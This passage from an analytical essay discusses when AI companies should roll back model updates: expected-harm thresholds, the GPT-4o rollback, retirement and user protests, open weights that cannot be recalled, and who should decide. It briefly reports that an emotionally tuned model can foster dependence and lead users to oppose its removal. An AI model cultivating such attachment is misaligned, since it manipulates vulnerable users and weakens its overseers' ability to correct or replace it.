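| Update whose earlier version has a serious fault | 120 | 30 | 25% |
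| Drug with no good substitute | 120 | 60 | 50% |

At 4%, the company should revert only in the first case. A low threshold makes sense for AI updates if reverting them does little harm. A company that waits for statistical significance before acting on a possible fatal harm will often wait too long.

But a low threshold causes many false alarms. If a company reverts every time p reaches 4%, about 24 of every 25 rollbacks will be unnecessary. If it watches for 20 different fatal harms, each with the same number of expected reports, there is a 68% chance that at least one will produce a signal this strong by luck in any two-week period. The company would often revert updates, including some that made the product safer. C must include these lost improvements.

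The company can avoid many unnecessary rollbacks by investigating for a day first. At a 4% probability, waiting another day adds about 0.23 expected deaths. During that day, staff can read the nine reports and replay the conversations on both versions. If the new version's replies are no worse, p may fall below the threshold, and the company avoids a rollback that would probably have caused two deaths with no benefit. If the replies are much worse, the company should revert immediately.

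The rule is harder to use when the harms are of different kinds. The natalizumab advisers had to weigh relapses against deaths, and an AI company may have to weigh deaths against millions of hours of lost convenience. For a possible catastrophe, both p and H may be little more than guesses. If there is one chance in 10,000 that an update will help somebody kill 100,000 people, the expected number of deaths is ten, but changing the guess to one in a million reduces it to 0.1. The calculation is still useful because the company has to state its assumptions to do it.

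### How cheap is a rollback?

The April 2025 rollback of GPT-4o took about a day. Rolling back an update may well take little technical work, but the earlier version can be dangerous itself. In the clinicians' comparison that OpenAI published in October 2025, the updated GPT-5 gave 39% to 52% fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o, so reverting to GPT-4o would have increased such replies by 64% to 108%. Reverting would have been justified only if the newer model had a fault more harmful than that increase.

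The earlier version may also lack security fixes. A version from two months ago might still be vulnerable to a jailbreak (a prompt that gets past a model's refusals) that the company has since trained its models to resist. The company can put its newest filters in front of the old model, but if nobody has tested that combination, the rollback is also a risky update.

Businesses have a different problem, because they build products and routines around how a model behaves. Even an improvement can break a program that expects answers in a certain format. AI companies can offer fixed versions, called snapshots, through their APIs so that customers choose when to switch versions. This makes ordinary updates less disruptive but complicates a safety rollback. If a customer's product relies on a faulty snapshot, reverting the chatbot doesn't help that product's users, and withdrawing the snapshot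 may break the product.

#### The removal and return of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. The change shows how users can react when a company suddenly takes away a version they depend on, although it wasn't a rollback. GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days, by Wu's count. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and one student told Sam Altman that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend".

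OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users within days. Altman wrote that "suddenly deprecating old models that users depended on in their workflows was a mistake", according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. VentureBeat reported that he also promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion or something similar, and 13% described depending on it for work. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they can't show how most users felt. Posts about having no choice were more likely to present the issue as one of users' rights. Lai argues that how a company makes a change can matter as much as the change itself.

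OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that newer models now had more warmth and more options for customising their style, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day (OpenAI, 2026). ChatGPT had several hundred million users, so that could still be hundreds of thousands of people. The share was probably higher among those who could choose GPT-4o, since OpenAI had restored it only for paying customers. Business and education customers could keep using it in their own customised chatbots until 3 April (OpenAI, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*).

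The protests continued. Wu collected 61,846 public posts with the hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026, and concludes that users do not necessarily see a newer model as a replacement for an older one.

It is hard to know how much weight these objections should have in a safety decision. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) relays a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal. If a version has made some users dependent on it, they will probably be among its loudest defenders, so their protests are poor evidence that it is safe. But their distress at losing it can be real, and suddenly losing a trusted chatbot could be dangerous for somebody already in crisis. C should therefore include that distress, even when the attachment is itself part of the harm.

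Users take time to become attached to a model, which is a strong argument for reverting early. The April 2025 update was in use for about five days, so few people could have come to depend on it. GPT-4o was much harder to remove after 451 days as the default. If a company delays a rollback to gather evidence, reverting may be harder by the time it is sure.

If a rollback is urgent, the company can't give two weeks' notice, but it can explain what it has changed and direct distressed users to help. It can also offer more time to some customers whom the danger doesn't affect. An accounting firm, for example, could probably keep using a version that is dangerous only to people who use it as a companion. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes temporary access to selected older models for organisations that need to adapt their work.

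### Released weights cannot be recalled

In October 2026, eight months after OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, supporters were still campaigning for the model. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese news article, describes a proposal by a supporter who goes by BlueBeba. OpenAI would publish GPT-4o's weights, but not its training data or methods, so that users could run the model themselves and OpenAI would no longer have to provide it.

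This would solve several problems with retirement. Users could keep a model they liked, and researchers could replay old conversations on it. Replaying them is already difficult for GPT-4o. Wu notes that OpenAI removed the continually updated version from its developer interface in February 2026 without publishing a fixed snapshot of that version. The most recent GPT-4o snapshot dates from November 2024, before the 2025 updates.

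But OpenAI could never take the model back, and it wouldn't know how many copies existed or who had them. Anybody could pass on a copy, retrain it or build it into another product under a different name. If a serious harm came to light, OpenAI could stop distributing the file, ask hosting sites to remove it, publish a warning and release a corrected version. Conscientious users would probably switch to the new version, but anybody who wanted the fault, such as a model that doesn't reliably refuse to help with weapons, would keep the old one.

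Once a developer releases a model's weights, people can go on copying them indefinitely, whereas drugs left in people's homes after a recall eventually run out or expire. The developer therefore can't rely on rolling back an update whenever there is weak evidence of harm. It has to find serious faults before release, and any that cause harm too rarely for testing to detect will remain in circulation. One compromise is to offer the model only through the company's own servers for several months before releasing the weights, which allows time for reports of common and moderately rare harms to arrive.

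### Who should make the decision?

The AI company has the data and can act fastest, but it loses money if it removes a popular version. OpenAI released the April 2025 update despite its testers' doubts because users liked the new version. It brought back GPT-4o that August while customers were cancelling subscriptions (Ticong, 2025, *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*). OpenAI says it restored the model because users needed more time to adapt and preferred its warmth, but outsiders can't tell how much the cancellations influenced the decision.

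Under the decision rule, commercial pressure could change the outcome even if nobody dismissed the danger. In the earlier example, C was two deaths and the company should have reverted at any probability above 1.7%. If executives privately gave lost subscriptions the same weight as ten more deaths, the threshold would rise to 10%, and they would leave the update in place despite a 4% chance that it was doubling suicides. The fault that makes an update harmful may also make it profitable, since a chatbot that encourages dependence keeps its users.

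As a safeguard, the company could write down its rollback thresholds before release, when nobody yet knows whether the update will be popular. It could also give safety staff the power to roll back the update, provided their pay and promotion don't depend on usage. Onakpoya and colleagues recommend similar measures for drugs: universal guidelines on when to withdraw them, and more use of temporary suspensions while studies are under way.

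The natalizumab case suggests a useful way to divide the power to suspend and resume a product. The manufacturer could suspend sales on its own, and did so within days, but it needed the FDA's approval to resume them. The FDA also had legal authority to stop the clinical trials. For AI, safety staff could revert an update immediately on a weak signal, but restoring it after a serious signal would require agreement from someone outside the company who doesn't share in the product's profits.

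An outside decision-maker, such as a regulator, may be too cautious about allowing an update to return, because it may be blamed more for a death caused by a product it allowed than for many smaller harms caused by removing one. It may also be slow, as the years of argument over rofecoxib showed. If every routine rollback needed outside approval, companies might avoid rollbacks, so approval should be required only for serious suspected harms and should have a short deadline.

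The outside body would also depend on the company for most of its evidence, so the company could influence the decision even without formally making it.
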